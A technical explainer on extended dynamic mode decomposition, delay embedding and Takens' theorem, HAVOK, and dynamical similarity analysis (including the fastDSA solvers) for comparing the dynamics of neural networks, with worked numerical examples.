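Plain DMD uses only the measured activities as observables. *A Data-Driven Approximation of the Koopman Operator* (Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley, 2014) introduced extended DMD, which lets the researcher choose a dictionary of observables, Ψ(x) = (ψ₁(x), …, ψ_N(x)). Extended DMD evaluates these observables at every state and then solves the same least-squares problem, with Ψ(X) and Ψ(X′) in place of X and X′.

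The nonlinear example shows how much the dictionary matters. The following fits use the four-point trajectory from (1, 0), and in one case also its mirror image from (−1, 0):

| Starting states | Dictionary | Fitted eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | x, y | 0.9, 0.39 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | x, y | 0.9, 1.11 |
| (1, 0) | x, y, x² | 0.9, 0.5, 0.81 |

Without x² in the dictionary, the estimated second eigenvalue depends on which states the recording contains. Fitting both runs together gives a value above 1, which predicts unlimited growth, although all of the system's trajectories decay to the origin. With x² included, four noise-free time points are enough to recover all three eigenvalues exactly.

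Williams, Kevrekidis and Rowley recommend Hermite polynomials for normally distributed data. For irregularly shaped regions, they recommend radial basis functions, which depend on the distance from chosen centres. They leave open which choice is best. DSA instead uses past measurements as the additional observables.

Dictionaries quickly become too large for direct computation. For 100 units, there are 176,851 products of activities up to the third degree, including the constant. *A Kernel-Based Approach to Data-Driven Koopman Spectral Analysis* (2014) avoids building such a list by using a kernel, which computes the dot product of two lifted states directly from the original states. For instance, (1 + xᵀx′)³ equals the dot product of two suitably weighted lists of all 176,851 terms, but takes only 100 multiplications and a cube to compute.

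The eigenvalues can be computed from these dot products alone. For any two matrices B and C, BC and CB have the same nonzero eigenvalues if both products exist. The large matrix Ψ(X′)Ψ(X)⁺ therefore has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Ψ(X)⁺Ψ(X′), which has one row and one column per sample. This smaller matrix equals Q⁺R, where Qᵢⱼ is the kernel evaluated at xᵢ and xⱼ, and Rᵢⱼ is the kernel evaluated at xᵢ and the successor of xⱼ. With 1,000 samples, these matrices are 1,000 by 1,000, regardless of the size of the dictionary.

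A large dictionary also makes a good fit less informative. If the dictionary has at least as many functions as there are samples, and the lifted samples are linearly independent, some matrix predicts every recorded step perfectly, even if the successors are random.

### What converges, and how spurious eigenvalues arise

*On Convergence of Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition to the Koopman Operator* (Korda and Mezić, 2017) analyzes two limits separately. In the first, the dictionary stays fixed while the number of samples grows. The fitted matrix then converges to a projection of the Koopman operator K, which replaces each Ku with the linear combination of dictionary functions that has the smallest average squared error over the distribution of sampled states. The limit therefore generally depends on where the data come from. With independent random samples, the gap between the fitted matrix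 and its limit shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples. The matrix also converges to this limit when the samples come from one long trajectory that visits states in the same proportions as the distribution.

In the second limit, the dictionary grows towards a complete basis. If K is bounded, the projected operator then converges to K on each fixed observable, so predictions over any fixed number of steps converge to the true values, on average over the sampled states. The guarantee for eigenvalues is weaker. Any sequence of fitted eigenvalues has a convergent subsequence, but its limit is certain to be a true eigenvalue only if the corresponding eigenfunctions do not converge weakly to zero. Functions converge weakly to zero when the average of their product with any fixed function tends to zero, as happens when they oscillate ever faster.

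For the doubling map, which sends x to 2x mod 1, the projected Koopman operator can have an eigenvalue that the true operator lacks. Suppose the dictionary contains the constant function and cos(2πkx) for k from 1 to N, and the samples are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The Koopman operator doubles the frequency of each cosine, so it sends those with k > N/2 outside the dictionary. The resulting functions are uncorrelated with everything in the dictionary, so the best prediction of them is zero, and the projected operator has the eigenvalue 0 for every N. The true operator does not have this eigenvalue, because u(2x mod 1) can vanish for every x only if u is zero everywhere. The false eigenfunctions are the cosines with k > N/2, which converge weakly to zero as N grows.

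Korda and Mezić suggest detecting such cases by measuring how rapidly a fitted eigenfunction oscillates. A later variant, residual DMD, instead estimates how far each fitted eigenfunction is from satisfying Kφ = λφ.

Limited data also cause errors. Korda and Mezić fitted the map x → 2x² − 1, a rescaled logistic map, with polynomials up to degree eight. They compared fits from 100, 1,000 and 100,000 samples with the exact projection. Accurate eigenvalues required a relatively large number of samples, but predictions from 100 samples were already about as good as those from the exact projection. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the eigenvalues are right, so any method that compares networks by their eigenvalues needs to check the eigenvalues separately.

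### How conjugacy appears in the operators

Suppose that h conjugates f and g, so that h∘f = g∘h. Any observable v on the second system then becomes an observable on the first if we relabel the state before measuring it. The composition operator C_h does exactly this:

(C_h v)(x) = v(h(x)).

Applying the definitions one at a time gives

(C_h K_g v)(x) = (K_g v)(h(x)) = v(g(h(x))) = v(h(f(x))) = (C_h v)(f(x)) = (K_f C_h v)(x).

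Since this holds for every v and every x,

C_h K_g = K_f C_h.

This intertwining relation is what makes a comparison of operators informative about conjugacy. Although h may be nonlinear, C_h is linear. If v is an eigenfunction of K_g with eigenvalue λ, then

K_f(C_h v) = C_h(K_g v) = λ(C_h v),

so C_h v is an eigenfunction of K_f with the same eigenvalue. The inverse of h carries eigenvalues in the other direction. A semiconjugacy transfers them in one direction only, from the reduced system to the full one. That is why the two-unit networks with eigenvalues 0.3 and −0.3 for the shared activity both have the eigenvalue 0.9 of their common reduced rule.

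Godara and colleagues also write the relation in matrix form. If the matrices F and G describe the two systems in chosen dictionaries, and P expresses the second dictionary, evaluated at h(x), in terms of the first, then PF = GP. In the worked example, let h(x, y) = (x, y − x²/0.31). The new coordinates a and b follow the linear rule a → 0.9a, b → 0.5b, and with the dictionary (a, b, a²), G is diagonal with entries 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. The matrix P has rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, −3.23) and (0, 0, 1). The nonlinear relabelling of states is therefore a linear change of coordinates for observables. Methods that search only over rotations cannot find this P, because it is a shear.

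Eigenvalues transfer provided that C_h v belongs to the space of functions on which K_f acts. For example, the rules x → 0.5x and x → 0.8x are conjugate. The observable x has eigenvalue 0.8 under the second rule, and its counterpart under the first is the conjugacy itself, sign(x)|x|^0.322, which is not smooth at 0. If we allow only polynomials, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on for the first system and 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on for the second, so the lists differ even though the systems are conjugate. If we allow all continuous functions, |x|ᵃ is an eigenfunction of both systems for every positive a. Both systems then have every number between 0 and 1 as an eigenvalue, so the lists no longer distinguish them.

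The choice of dictionary thus partly determines which kind of equivalence a comparison can detect. The dictionaries must also be comparable across systems. Germain and colleagues note that the operators of different systems naturally act on different function spaces, so they restrict all the operators to one common space before measuring distances.

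## Delay embedding and the reconstruction of hidden state

Dynamic mode decomposition works well when the measured activities determine what happens next. Neural recordings rarely meet this condition, because electrodes pick up only a small fraction of the neurons that affect a circuit's later activity. Delay embedding replaces the missing variables with past values of the measured ones.

### Six values and a hidden unit

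Suppose a recording repeats the values 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0. The present value does not fix the next one, since a 1 can come before another 1 or before a 0. Two successive values do fix it:

x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t−1).

We get this sequence by recording one coordinate of a point that moves around a circle in steps of 60 degrees. When the recorded value is 0, the unrecorded coordinate determines whether the next value is 1 or −1. The previous value supplies the same information.

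A least-squares fit from the present value alone gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), which predicts rapid decay, although the recording never decays. Fitting the pair (x(t−1), x(t)) instead gives the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues have magnitude 1 and angles of ±60 degrees, so it correctly predicts a steady oscillation with a period of six steps.

Delays can also stand in for a hidden unit. Suppose we record only unit 1 of the first two-unit network (self-weight 0.6, inhibition 0.3), which gives 1, 0.6, 0.45, 0.378. Rearranging the network's rule gives

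x₂(t) = (0.6 x₁(t) − x₁(t+1)) / 0.3,

so two successive readings of unit 1 reveal unit 2. Unit 1 therefore follows a rule of its own, x₁(t+1) = 1.2x₁(t) − 0.27x₁(t−1), which has the network's eigenvalues, 0.3 and 0.9.

### Takens' theorem

Floris Takens proved in 1981 that this works for almost any smooth system. Gutman (2015), in *Takens' embedding theorem with a continuous observable*, gives the exact conditions. The states must form a compact manifold of dimension d, such as a circle (d = 1) or the surface of a doughnut (d = 2). The rule f must be smooth with a smooth inverse, and the measurement h must be smooth. Then, for generic f and h, the delay map

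F(x) = (h(x), h(f(x)), …, h(f²ᵈ(x)))

is an embedding, which means that it is smooth, gives different states different lists, and has a smooth inverse on the set of lists it produces. Each list contains 2d + 1 readings. Since f is invertible, present and past readings work as well as present and future ones. The theorem assumes an autonomous system and noise-free readings. (Other theorems cover systems driven by inputs.) It also assumes readings from every initial state, which Gutman calls plainly unrealistic.

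Sauer (2006), in *Attractor Reconstruction I*, sketches where the number 2d + 1 comes from, using n independent measurements instead of delays. Covering a d-dimensional set with boxes of width ε takes about ε⁻ᵈ boxes, which form about ε⁻²ᵈ pairs. The measurements map a given pair to overlapping regions with probability about εⁿ, so the expected number of overlaps is about εⁿ⁻²ᵈ, which goes to zero as the boxes shrink only if n is greater than 2d. For example, a loop drawn in a plane may cross itself, but in three dimensions a slight change to the measurements removes the crossing.

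"Generic" means that exceptions are negligible in a topological sense, but they exist. In the two-unit network, the sum x₁ + x₂ shrinks by a factor of 0.3 at every step, whatever the difference between the units, so no number of delayed sums can reveal that difference. Recording x₁ + 0.99x₂ would reveal it in principle, but the difference would have a weight of only 0.005 in the recorded value.

### Fractal attractors and the condition on cycles

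Chaotic attractors are often fractals, not manifolds. *Embedology* (Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli, 1991) extended Takens' theorem to them using the box-counting dimension, the number d for which the count of boxes of side ε needed to cover the set grows as ε⁻ᵈ when ε shrinks. More than 2d readings are enough, even if the surrounding state space has many more dimensions. For example, the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, has an attractor of dimension slightly above 2, so five readings are enough, compared with the seven that Takens' theorem gives for a three-dimensional manifold.

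The extension also keeps the system fixed and varies only the measurement. In exchange, it needs a condition on cycles. For every p up to the number of readings, the states that repeat after p steps must form a set of dimension less than p/2. (The derivative of fᵖ must also have distinct eigenvalues along these cycles.)

Sauer shows that reconstruction fails when the delay equals an oscillator's full period, because every reading in the list is then the same. It also fails at half a period, because any continuous measurement then gives some pair of opposite states the same list. In the six-value example, x(t−3) always equals −x(t), so including it in the list adds no information. Gutman notes that sampling a smooth flow fast enough rules out such short cycles.

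Fast sampling doesn't help with fixed points, which repeat at every step. Some memory networks store a direction as a position on a ring of fixed points. The ring has dimension 1, but the condition for p = 1 requires a dimension less than ½. When the network is at rest, delayed readings only repeat the present one, and any continuous measurement takes the same value at two or more points on the ring. One neuron therefore cannot distinguish all the stored directions, however long we record it, but several neurons together usually can.

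The readings don't have to be evenly spaced in time. Sauer considers a neuron that integrates a positive signal from the system and fires whenever the total reaches a threshold. For generic signals, more than 2d successive intervals between spikes identify the state if the attractor contains only finitely many fixed points.

### What the reconstruction preserves

Let G be the rule that takes each delay list to the next one. Then F(f(x)) = G(F(x)), so the reconstruction is smoothly conjugate to the original system. The properties that carry over include the fixed points and cycles and, according to *Stabilizing Embedology* (Eftekhari, Yap and colleagues, 2016), the dimension of the attractor and the Lyapunov exponents, which measure how quickly nearby trajectories separate. Two networks have conjugate reconstructions if and only if their attractors are conjugate.

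Delay embedding does not preserve distances between states. Two neurons in the same network can give reconstructions with very different shapes, and in general no rotation aligns them. Consider a point moving around a circle of radius 1, with its horizontal coordinate recorded at every degree. The top and bottom of the circle are 2 apart, but their two-reading lists, (0, 0.017) and (0, −0.017), are only 0.035 apart. The lists for the leftmost and rightmost points are 2.83 apart. The reconstruction is a valid embedding, but it squashes the circle into a thin ellipse, and noise of 0.01 in each reading can easily hide whether the point is in the top or bottom half.

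Eftekhari and colleagues call an embedding stable if

ε₁ ≤ ‖F(x) − F(y)‖² / (M‖x − y‖²) ≤ ε₂

for every pair of different states, where M is the number of readings and ε₁ and ε₂ are positive constants. The closer the constants are, the less the reconstruction distorts the attractor. In the circle example, using 180 readings, which cover half a cycle, makes them equal. The paper proves that the delay map is stable for most measurements if a quantity called the stable rank is large enough relative to the attractor's dimension. The stable rank typically grows in proportion to M for predictable systems. For highly unpredictable ones, it soon levels off, so further delays bring little improvement.

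Noise can also make a hidden variable unrecoverable in practice. In the two-unit network, independent errors of 0.01 in the readings of unit 1 become errors of about 0.04 in the inferred value of unit 2. If the inhibition were 0.03 instead of 0.3, the errors in unit 2 would be about 0.4. Casdagli, Eubank and colleagues (1991), in *State Space Reconstruction in the Presence of Noise*, show that when the dimension and Lyapunov exponents are large enough, noise amplification becomes extremely large whatever reconstruction one uses. The series is then effectively random, even though a deterministic rule generated it. Takens' theorem does not bound these errors. Yap, Eftekhari and Wakin (2014), in *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding*, observe that practitioners usually take more delays than the theorem requires.

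### From a Hankel matrix to a fitted operator

To fit a rule to delayed data, we arrange the recording in a Hankel matrix, in which each row is the row above it shifted by one time step. With three readings per column, one full period of the six-value example gives

1  1  0  −1  −1  0
1  0  −1  −1  0  1
0  −1  −1  0  1  1

Each column is a short window of the recording, and the next column is the window that starts one time step later. If there are several neurons, each column contains the windows of all of them, so 100 neurons and 20 readings per window give columns of 2,000 numbers.

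The next step, as before, is the singular value decomposition H = UΣVᵀ. The patterns in U now extend over time, and V holds the coordinates of each window. The singular values of the matrix above are 2.45, 2.45 and 0. The last is zero because the third row is the second minus the first. Two coordinates therefore describe the data completely, and in these coordinates the six windows form a regular hexagon. The least-squares matrix that predicts each point from the one before is a rotation by 60 degrees.

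If we use only two readings per window, the windows form a squashed hexagon. But the columns of V are scaled to equal size, which makes the hexagon regular again, so the fit is the same rotation.

Engineers and climate scientists had used singular value decompositions of Hankel matrices for decades before Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2016) connected the approach to Koopman operators in *Chaos as an Intermittently Forced Linear System*. They called their version the Hankel alternative view of Koopman (HAVOK).

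### Delays as observables

A measurement taken one step later is also an observable of the present state. If the first row of the Hankel matrix contains values of h, the second contains values of Kh, the third K²h, and so on. Applying K to the list h, Kh, …, Kᵐ⁻¹h replaces each entry with the next. Only the new last entry, Kᵐh, may fall outside the original list, so the fit needs to predict only that entry.

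Delays can supply useful nonlinear observables without anyone choosing them. In the earlier nonlinear system, x → 0.9x and y → 0.5y + x², a linear fit needed x² in the dictionary. Suppose we record only y, starting from (1, 0), which gives 0, 1, 1.31, 1.3111. These values satisfy

y(t+1) = 1.31 y(t) − 0.405 y(t−1)

exactly, with the correct eigenvalues 0.81 and 0.5. The delays work because x(t)² equals y(t+1) − 0.5y(t). The eigenvalue 0.9 is missing because y depends only on the square of x. Three successive readings of x + y would recover all three eigenvalues.

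Arbabi and Mezić (2016), in *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties*, prove a convergence result for ergodic systems, in which averages along almost every long trajectory equal averages over the attractor. If h belongs to a k-dimensional invariant subspace, then h, Kh, …, Kᵏ⁻¹h span the smallest invariant subspace containing h, and the fitted eigenvalues converge to the true ones as the recording grows. If h is also continuous and the attractor satisfies an additional assumption, the result holds for almost every trajectory that starts outside the attractor and approaches it.

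### Forced and closed models

The Lorenz system does not satisfy the finite-dimensional assumption. Arbabi and Mezić explain that the only Koopman eigenvalue on its attractor is 1, and that the corresponding eigenfunction is constant. For a typical measurement, each additional delay therefore adds an observable that is not a weighted sum of the earlier ones. The leading patterns in the decomposition still stabilize as the recording gets longer, but this does not imply that a finite linear rule governs them.

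Brunton and colleagues deal with this by leaving one coordinate unexplained. They fit a linear model to the first r − 1 coordinates and treat the last one, v_r, as an outside force:

dv/dt = Av + Bv_r.

For the Lorenz system, they record x and use 14 coordinates, with the 15th as the force. The force is close to zero most of the time and bursts nearly one cycle before the trajectory changes lobes, although occasionally the trajectory changes lobes without a burst. A model fitted to the first 50 time units reproduces the main lobe changes in the next 50, but it receives the force from the new recording, so this is not an independent forecast. Without the force, A produces almost pure oscillations (one pair of eigenvalues gives slow growth) and cannot generate the irregular switching.

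The choice of measurement also matters here. Reversing the signs of x and y leaves the Lorenz equations unchanged, so a recording of z cannot show which lobe the trajectory is on. *A multichannel generalization of the HAVOK method* (2025) extends HAVOK to several time series because reconstruction from a single badly chosen series fails.

Methods for comparing networks usually have no forcing term. Ostrow and colleagues cite HAVOK, but their method fits a closed model, in which all r coordinates at one step predict all r at the next. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) also fits a closed model, and chooses r automatically from the singular values. The terminology can hide this difference from HAVOK. *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021) notes that people also call HAVOK "Hankel-DMD", which is Arbabi and Mezić's name for their closed version.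 A closed model conveniently summarises each system in one square matrix, but the comparison discards the residual, which contains whatever the matrix cannot predict. For a chaotic system, that may include the timing of the switches.

The logistic map with k = 4 is an extreme case. It sends x and 1 − x to the same next state, and a long trajectory visits both equally often, so x has no correlation with any later value. After we subtract the mean, the best linear prediction of the next value is zero, however many delays we include. With unlimited data, the fitted matrix only shifts the window by one step, and all its eigenvalues are 0. The tent map gives the same matrix, as one might hope, since the two maps are conjugate, but so does a series of independent random numbers. The present value of the logistic map is its whole state, so no state is hidden. The list of delays lacks the observable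 x², which would make the logistic map exactly predictable but would not help with the random numbers.

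## Dynamical similarity analysis step by step

Ostrow and colleagues built dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) from closed delay models and a Procrustes distance they modified. The models give one square matrix per system, and the modified distance aligns these matrices instead of clouds of points.

### From two recordings to two matrices

The data for each network form an array with four indices: condition (a stimulus or context), trial, time step and unit. Both arrays cover the same conditions, but they may differ in the number of trials, time steps and units. The samples must be evenly spaced in time. The procedure is then:

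1. Replace each time step with a window of p successive readings. No window crosses from one trial into the next.
2. Collect the windows of all trials and conditions in a Hankel matrix, take its singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, and keep the r leading coordinates of each window from V.
3. Find by least squares the r × r matrix A that best predicts the coordinates of each window from those of the window before it.
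4. Do the same for the other network with the same r. This gives two matrices, A_x and A_y.
5. Search for the orthogonal matrix C that brings CA_yC⁻¹ as close as possible to A_x. The remaining gap is the score.

In one experiment, Ostrow and colleagues reduced each network's activity to 10 principal components and used 75 delays. Each window therefore had 750 numbers, which they compressed to r = 100. Only r has to be the same for both networks.

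The paper calls the third step reduced-rank regression, but its formula is ordinary least squares among the r leading coordinates, which is usually known as principal component regression. Ostrow and Murphy's code in *Tutorial 5* also uses principal component regression by default, with reduced-rank regression as an option. Principal component regression keeps the patterns that vary most. Reduced-rank regression first fits a matrix to all the coordinates and then keeps the combinations that the matrix predicts best, so it can retain a weak but predictable signal that principal component regression would discard.

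The second step also whitens the data, giving every retained coordinate the same overall size, as in the squashed hexagon example. Suppose one recording is an invertible linear map of the other, such as a shear. If r is large enough to keep every coordinate that varies, whitening leaves only a rotation or reflection between the two recordings. The search in the last step removes this difference, so the shear doesn't affect DSA's result. With a smaller r this holds only approximately, because a shear can change which patterns are largest and therefore kept.

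### Why a rule transforms differently from a cloud of states

Procrustes distance rotates a cloud of states by replacing X with CX. The same operation doesn't work for a matrix of dynamics. If x(t+1) = Ax(t) and the new coordinates are y = Cx, then

y(t+1) = Cx(t+1) = CAx(t) = CAC⁻¹y(t).

Here C⁻¹ converts y to the old coordinates, A moves the state one step, and C converts the result to the new coordinates.

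Multiplying A by C alone would turn every arrow of the vector field but leave it at its old position. For example, all arrows of dx/dt = −x in the plane point towards the origin. Turning each arrow by 180 degrees gives dx/dt = x, where all arrows point away from the origin and the attractor has become a repelling fixed point. If we turn the positions as well, each arrow still points towards the origin, and the rule is unchanged.

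The score is therefore

d(A_x, A_y) = min ‖A_x − CA_yC⁻¹‖ over all orthogonal matrices C,

where C⁻¹ = Cᵀ and ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. Ostrow and colleagues call this Procrustes analysis over vector fields. They also define an angular form,

θ(A_x, A_y) = min arccos [ tr(A_xᵀCA_yC⁻¹) / (‖A_x‖ · ‖A_y‖) ],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace here equals the dot product of the two matrices if we read each as a long list of numbers. The angle lies between 0 and π. Multiplying out the square in the first formula gives

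‖A_x − CA_yC⁻¹‖² = ‖A_x‖² + ‖A_y‖² − 2 tr(A_xᵀCA_yC⁻¹),

so the same C is best for both forms.

The angular form ignores the overall scale of a matrix, which is risky for dynamics matrices. If one system multiplies both of its coordinates by 0.9 at each step and another multiplies both by 0.5, the angle between their matrices is 0 and the distance is 0.57. After ten steps, the first system retains 35 per cent of its state and the second 0.1 per cent. The current DSA package, documented on PyPI's *Generalized DSA* page, uses the angular form by default.

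### Why the score is a metric

The proof relies on the fact that multiplying a matrix by an orthogonal matrix on either side leaves its size ‖·‖ unchanged. Symmetry follows because

‖A − CBCᵀ‖ = ‖CᵀAC − B‖,

so every alignment of B to A corresponds to an equally good alignment of A to B. For the triangle inequality, let C₁ be the best alignment of B to A, and C₂ the best alignment of D to B. The product C₁C₂ is also orthogonal, so it is a candidate for aligning D to A, and

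d(A, D) ≤ ‖A − C₁C₂DC₂ᵀC₁ᵀ‖
≤ ‖A − C₁BC₁ᵀ‖ + ‖C₁(B − C₂DC₂ᵀ)C₁ᵀ‖
= d(A, B) + d(B, D).

The distance is zero exactly when some rotation or reflection turns one matrix into the other. It is therefore a metric only when we treat matrices that differ by such a change of coordinates as identical.

Ostrow and colleagues mention that one can search over all invertible matrices instead if the aim is only to identify conjugacy, but the measure then loses its metric properties. For example, it may not be symmetric, because the distance can depend on which matrix is transformed. Let A be the diagonal matrix with 0.5 in both places, and let B have rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5). Stretching one coordinate of B shrinks the entry 1, so the distance from A to the transformed B can come arbitrarily close to 0. If we transform A instead, the distance is always 1, because no change of coordinates affects A.

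In one special case, the score depends only on eigenvalues. A matrix is normal if AAᵀ = AᵀA, which means that it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, possibly complex. Ostrow and colleagues give the result that for two normal matrices, the score equals the 2-Wasserstein distance between their eigenvalues. To compute this distance, pair each eigenvalue of one matrix with an eigenvalue of the other so that the sum of squared gaps is as small as possible, then take the square root. (The usual definition averages the squared gaps, which divides the result by √r.)

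The proof first rotates both matrices to diagonal form. Any further rotation mixes the possible pairings of their diagonal entries in proportions given by the squares of the rotation's entries, and no mixture can do better than the best single pairing.

This argument is sound for symmetric matrices, whose eigenvalues are real. Other normal matrices, such as rotations, can have complex eigenvalues. Diagonalizing them then requires complex coordinates, which the search over real C excludes, so the score can be larger than the Wasserstein distance. For example, suppose one normal matrix has eigenvalues 0.8 ± 0.5i and 0, and another has eigenvalues ±0.5i and 0.8. The best pairing gives a Wasserstein distance of 1.07, but it matches one member of a complex pair to a complex eigenvalue and the other to a real one, which no real rotation can do. The best real C gives a score of 1.20.

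### Equal eigenvalues and different transients

Three small matrices show what the score registers:

P = diag(0.9, 0.5)
Q = diag(0.5, 0.9)
R = the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5)

All three matrices have the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. P and Q describe the same system with its units numbered differently. Swapping the two coordinates turns Q into P, so d(P, Q) = 0.

For P and R, only the symmetric part of R affects the dot product with P, because P is symmetric. This part has rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and its eigenvalues are 1.239 and 0.161. The largest possible dot product pairs the larger eigenvalues with each other and the smaller ones with each other:

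0.9 × 1.239 + 0.5 × 0.161 = 1.195.

Since ‖P‖² = 1.06 and ‖R‖² = 2.06, the score is

d(P, R) = √(1.06 + 2.06 − 2 × 1.195) ≈ 0.85,

and the angle is about 0.63. A general invertible C would give 0. The eigenvectors of R are (1, 0) and (1, −0.4), and a shear that makes them perpendicular turns R into P. No rotation can do this, because the angle between them is only 22 degrees and rotations preserve angles.

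The difference between P and R matters if they are the weight matrices of two networks. In R, unit 2 excites unit 1 with a weight of 1, and unit 1 has no connection to unit 2. A pulse that starts the network at (0, 1) leads to (1, 0.5), (1.4, 0.25) and (1.51, 0.125), after which activity decays. The length of the activity vector grows to about 1.5 times its starting value, although both eigenvalues are below 1. This growth, called transient amplification, is possible only if the eigenvectors are not perpendicular. Under P, activity shrinks at every step from every starting state. A readout that responds when the activity vector is longer than 1.2 would therefore respond to the pulse in R but not in P.

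Ostrow, Eisen and Kozachkov (*DSA*) say in their code repository that the orthogonal search compares transients as well as eigenvalues. They recommend comparing the eigenvalues alone for users who care only about conjugacy. Godara and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that the change of coordinates between two conjugate systems need not be orthogonal.

DSA compares the matrices after whitening, so it would not usually return 0.85 for recordings of these two networks. Suppose independent noise of equal strength drives every unit, and we apply the procedure to long recordings without delays. The fitted matrix for P is still P. In the network with matrix R, unit 1's activity has a standard deviation of 4.9, compared with 1.2 for unit 2, so the influence of unit 2 is much weaker relative to unit 1's usual fluctuations than its weight suggests. Up to a rotation, the whitened matrix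 has rows (0.9, 0.33) and (0, 0.5). The distance from P falls to 0.25 and the angle to 0.23. The score thus depends partly on the noise and inputs that determine which states the recording contains.

### Searching for the best rotation

Because C appears on both sides of the matrix, the exact solution of the ordinary Procrustes problem does not apply, and no exact formula is available in general. Ostrow and colleagues therefore use gradient descent.

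A plain gradient step would make C slightly non-orthogonal. They avoid this with the Cayley transform,

C = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹,

where S is any matrix with Sᵀ = −S. The formula always gives an orthogonal matrix, so the optimiser can change the r(r − 1)/2 free entries of S without any constraint. For r = 2, S has one free entry s, and C is a rotation by 2 arctan(s). Aligning Q to P requires a rotation by 90 degrees, which corresponds to s = 1.

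The Cayley transform produces only rotations, which have determinant 1. Reflections have determinant −1, and no continuous path of orthogonal matrices connects the two sets. Ostrow and colleagues therefore run a second search, in which they first swap two coordinates of one matrix, and keep the smaller of the two results. Without the second search, the score can be wrong. For example, suppose one system turns the state by 90 degrees anticlockwise at each step and shrinks it by a factor of 0.9, and another does the same clockwise. Rotating the coordinates changes neither matrix, so every rotation gives a distance of 2.55, while a reflection gives 0. The second search is needed only when r is even. When r is odd, −I has determinant −1 but leaves every dynamics matrix unchanged, so rotations alone can reach the minimum.

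The problem is also non-convex, so a search can stop before it reaches the global minimum. For P and Q, the distance after a rotation by an angle α is 0.57 · |cos α|. The starting point α = 0 gives the worst alignment, but the slope of the squared distance is zero there, so gradient descent would never move. Adding a small random displacement to the starting point avoids this.

Local minima are harder to escape. Suppose two identical systems each have one direction that decays by a factor of 0.9 per step and a plane in which the state rotates by 90 degrees and shrinks by a factor of 0.3 per step. If the search starts near an alignment that reverses the slow direction, the two systems appear to rotate in opposite directions. The distance there is 0.85, and no small change of C reduces it. To reach the correct answer of 0, the search would have to pass through alignments with a distance of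 about 1.4. A computed score is therefore only an upper bound on the true minimum, and the smallest result from several random starts is the best estimate. Computed scores can also violate the triangle inequality, although exact scores satisfy it.

Ostrow and colleagues found that the score levelled off after roughly 200 iterations of Adam, a standard gradient method, at a learning rate of 0.01. The current package defaults to 1,500 iterations at a learning rate of 0.005, and its documentation suggests experimenting with these settings. In their work, one comparison took between 30 seconds and a few minutes on a V100 graphics processor. This is acceptable for a few networks, but comparing every pair among 200 networks requires 19,900 comparisons, which would take about a week at 30 seconds each.

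### Faster solvers

Behrad and colleagues address this cost in fastDSA, which keeps the same objective but handles the orthogonality constraint more cheaply. They propose three solvers.

The penalty solver lets C be any square matrix and minimises

‖A_x − CA_yCᵀ‖² + λ‖CᵀC − I‖²,

where λ sets the cost of departing from orthogonality. At the end, it replaces C with the nearest orthogonal matrix and, if necessary, changes a sign to make it a rotation. When r is even, this last change can discard a reflection that was the correct answer, so a separate search over reflections would still be needed.

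The Riemannian solver treats the set of orthogonal matrices as a curved surface. At each step, it removes the part of the gradient that points off the surface, moves along what remains, and maps the result back to the surface.

The Landing solver uses the same direction but omits the mapping. Its update is

C_new = C − η [ skew(GCᵀ)C + λ(CCᵀ − I)C ],

where G is the gradient of the squared distance, η is the step size, and skew(M) = (M − Mᵀ)/2. The first term improves the alignment. Because each step is straight and the surface is curved, C drifts off it by an amount proportional to η², and the second term pulls it back.

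To compare the solvers, Behrad and colleagues generated pairs of matrices that were exact rotations or reflections of each other, so the correct distance was always 0. The sizes ranged from 2 × 2 to 256 × 256, with ten runs for each method and size. They counted any distance below 0.001 as correct.

| Solver | Run time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original DSA | Slower than penalty and Landing | Finds zero less often than Landing |
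| Penalty | Fastest by a small margin | Error grows with matrix size; correct zeros fall off rapidly above 2 × 2 |
| Riemannian | Faster than the original for small matrices (around 32 × 32), slower for large ones | Error grows with matrix size; correct zeros fall off rapidly above 2 × 2 |
| Landing | Close to penalty | Error shrinks with matrix size |

Behrad and colleagues recommend Landing as the default, which fits these results. The other two solvers' losses of accuracy are serious, since r is often 50 or more in practice. They are also surprising, because the test matrices were symmetric with positive eigenvalues. For symmetric matrices with distinct eigenvalues, the alignment problem has no false local minima, because if two eigenvalues are in the wrong order, rotating their directions towards a swap always reduces the distance. The errors therefore probably reflect slow or incomplete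 convergence under the shared fixed settings, and better tuning might reduce them. The test also doesn't measure how well Landing avoids the local minima of non-symmetric matrices, and fitted operators are usually non-symmetric.

All three solvers gave scores similar to those of the original method on simulated ring-attractor networks, whose fitted operators need not be symmetric. They needed more iterations, but each iteration took much less computation. In one comparison, the loss flattened after 84 iterations with the original method and after 117 with each new solver.

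The evidence supports an overall speed-up of at least ten times on these tasks, but not a more exact figure. Behrad and colleagues report a factor of about 15 in the results and at least 150 in the discussion for networks whose activity they deformed without changing the attractor. For networks in which they changed the ring into a line, they give factors of about 15 and about 100. Part of the gain may come from fastDSA's automatic choice of rank, since a lower rank would save time with any solver.

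### Removing the delays or the fitted operator

Ostrow and colleagues also tested whether DSA needs both delays and a fitted operator. They trained two recurrent networks to produce sine waves of various frequencies. One was a plain recurrent network and the other a gated recurrent unit (GRU), an architecture with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep. Both networks produce each wave by moving around a closed loop, but the loops have different shapes and arrangements in the two networks. The comparison used the angular form of each measure:

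| Measure | Delays | Fitted operator | Are the networks highly similar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance on average trajectories | No | No | No |
| Procrustes distance on delay-embedded average trajectories | Yes | No | No |
| DSA without delays | No | Yes | No |
| Full DSA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

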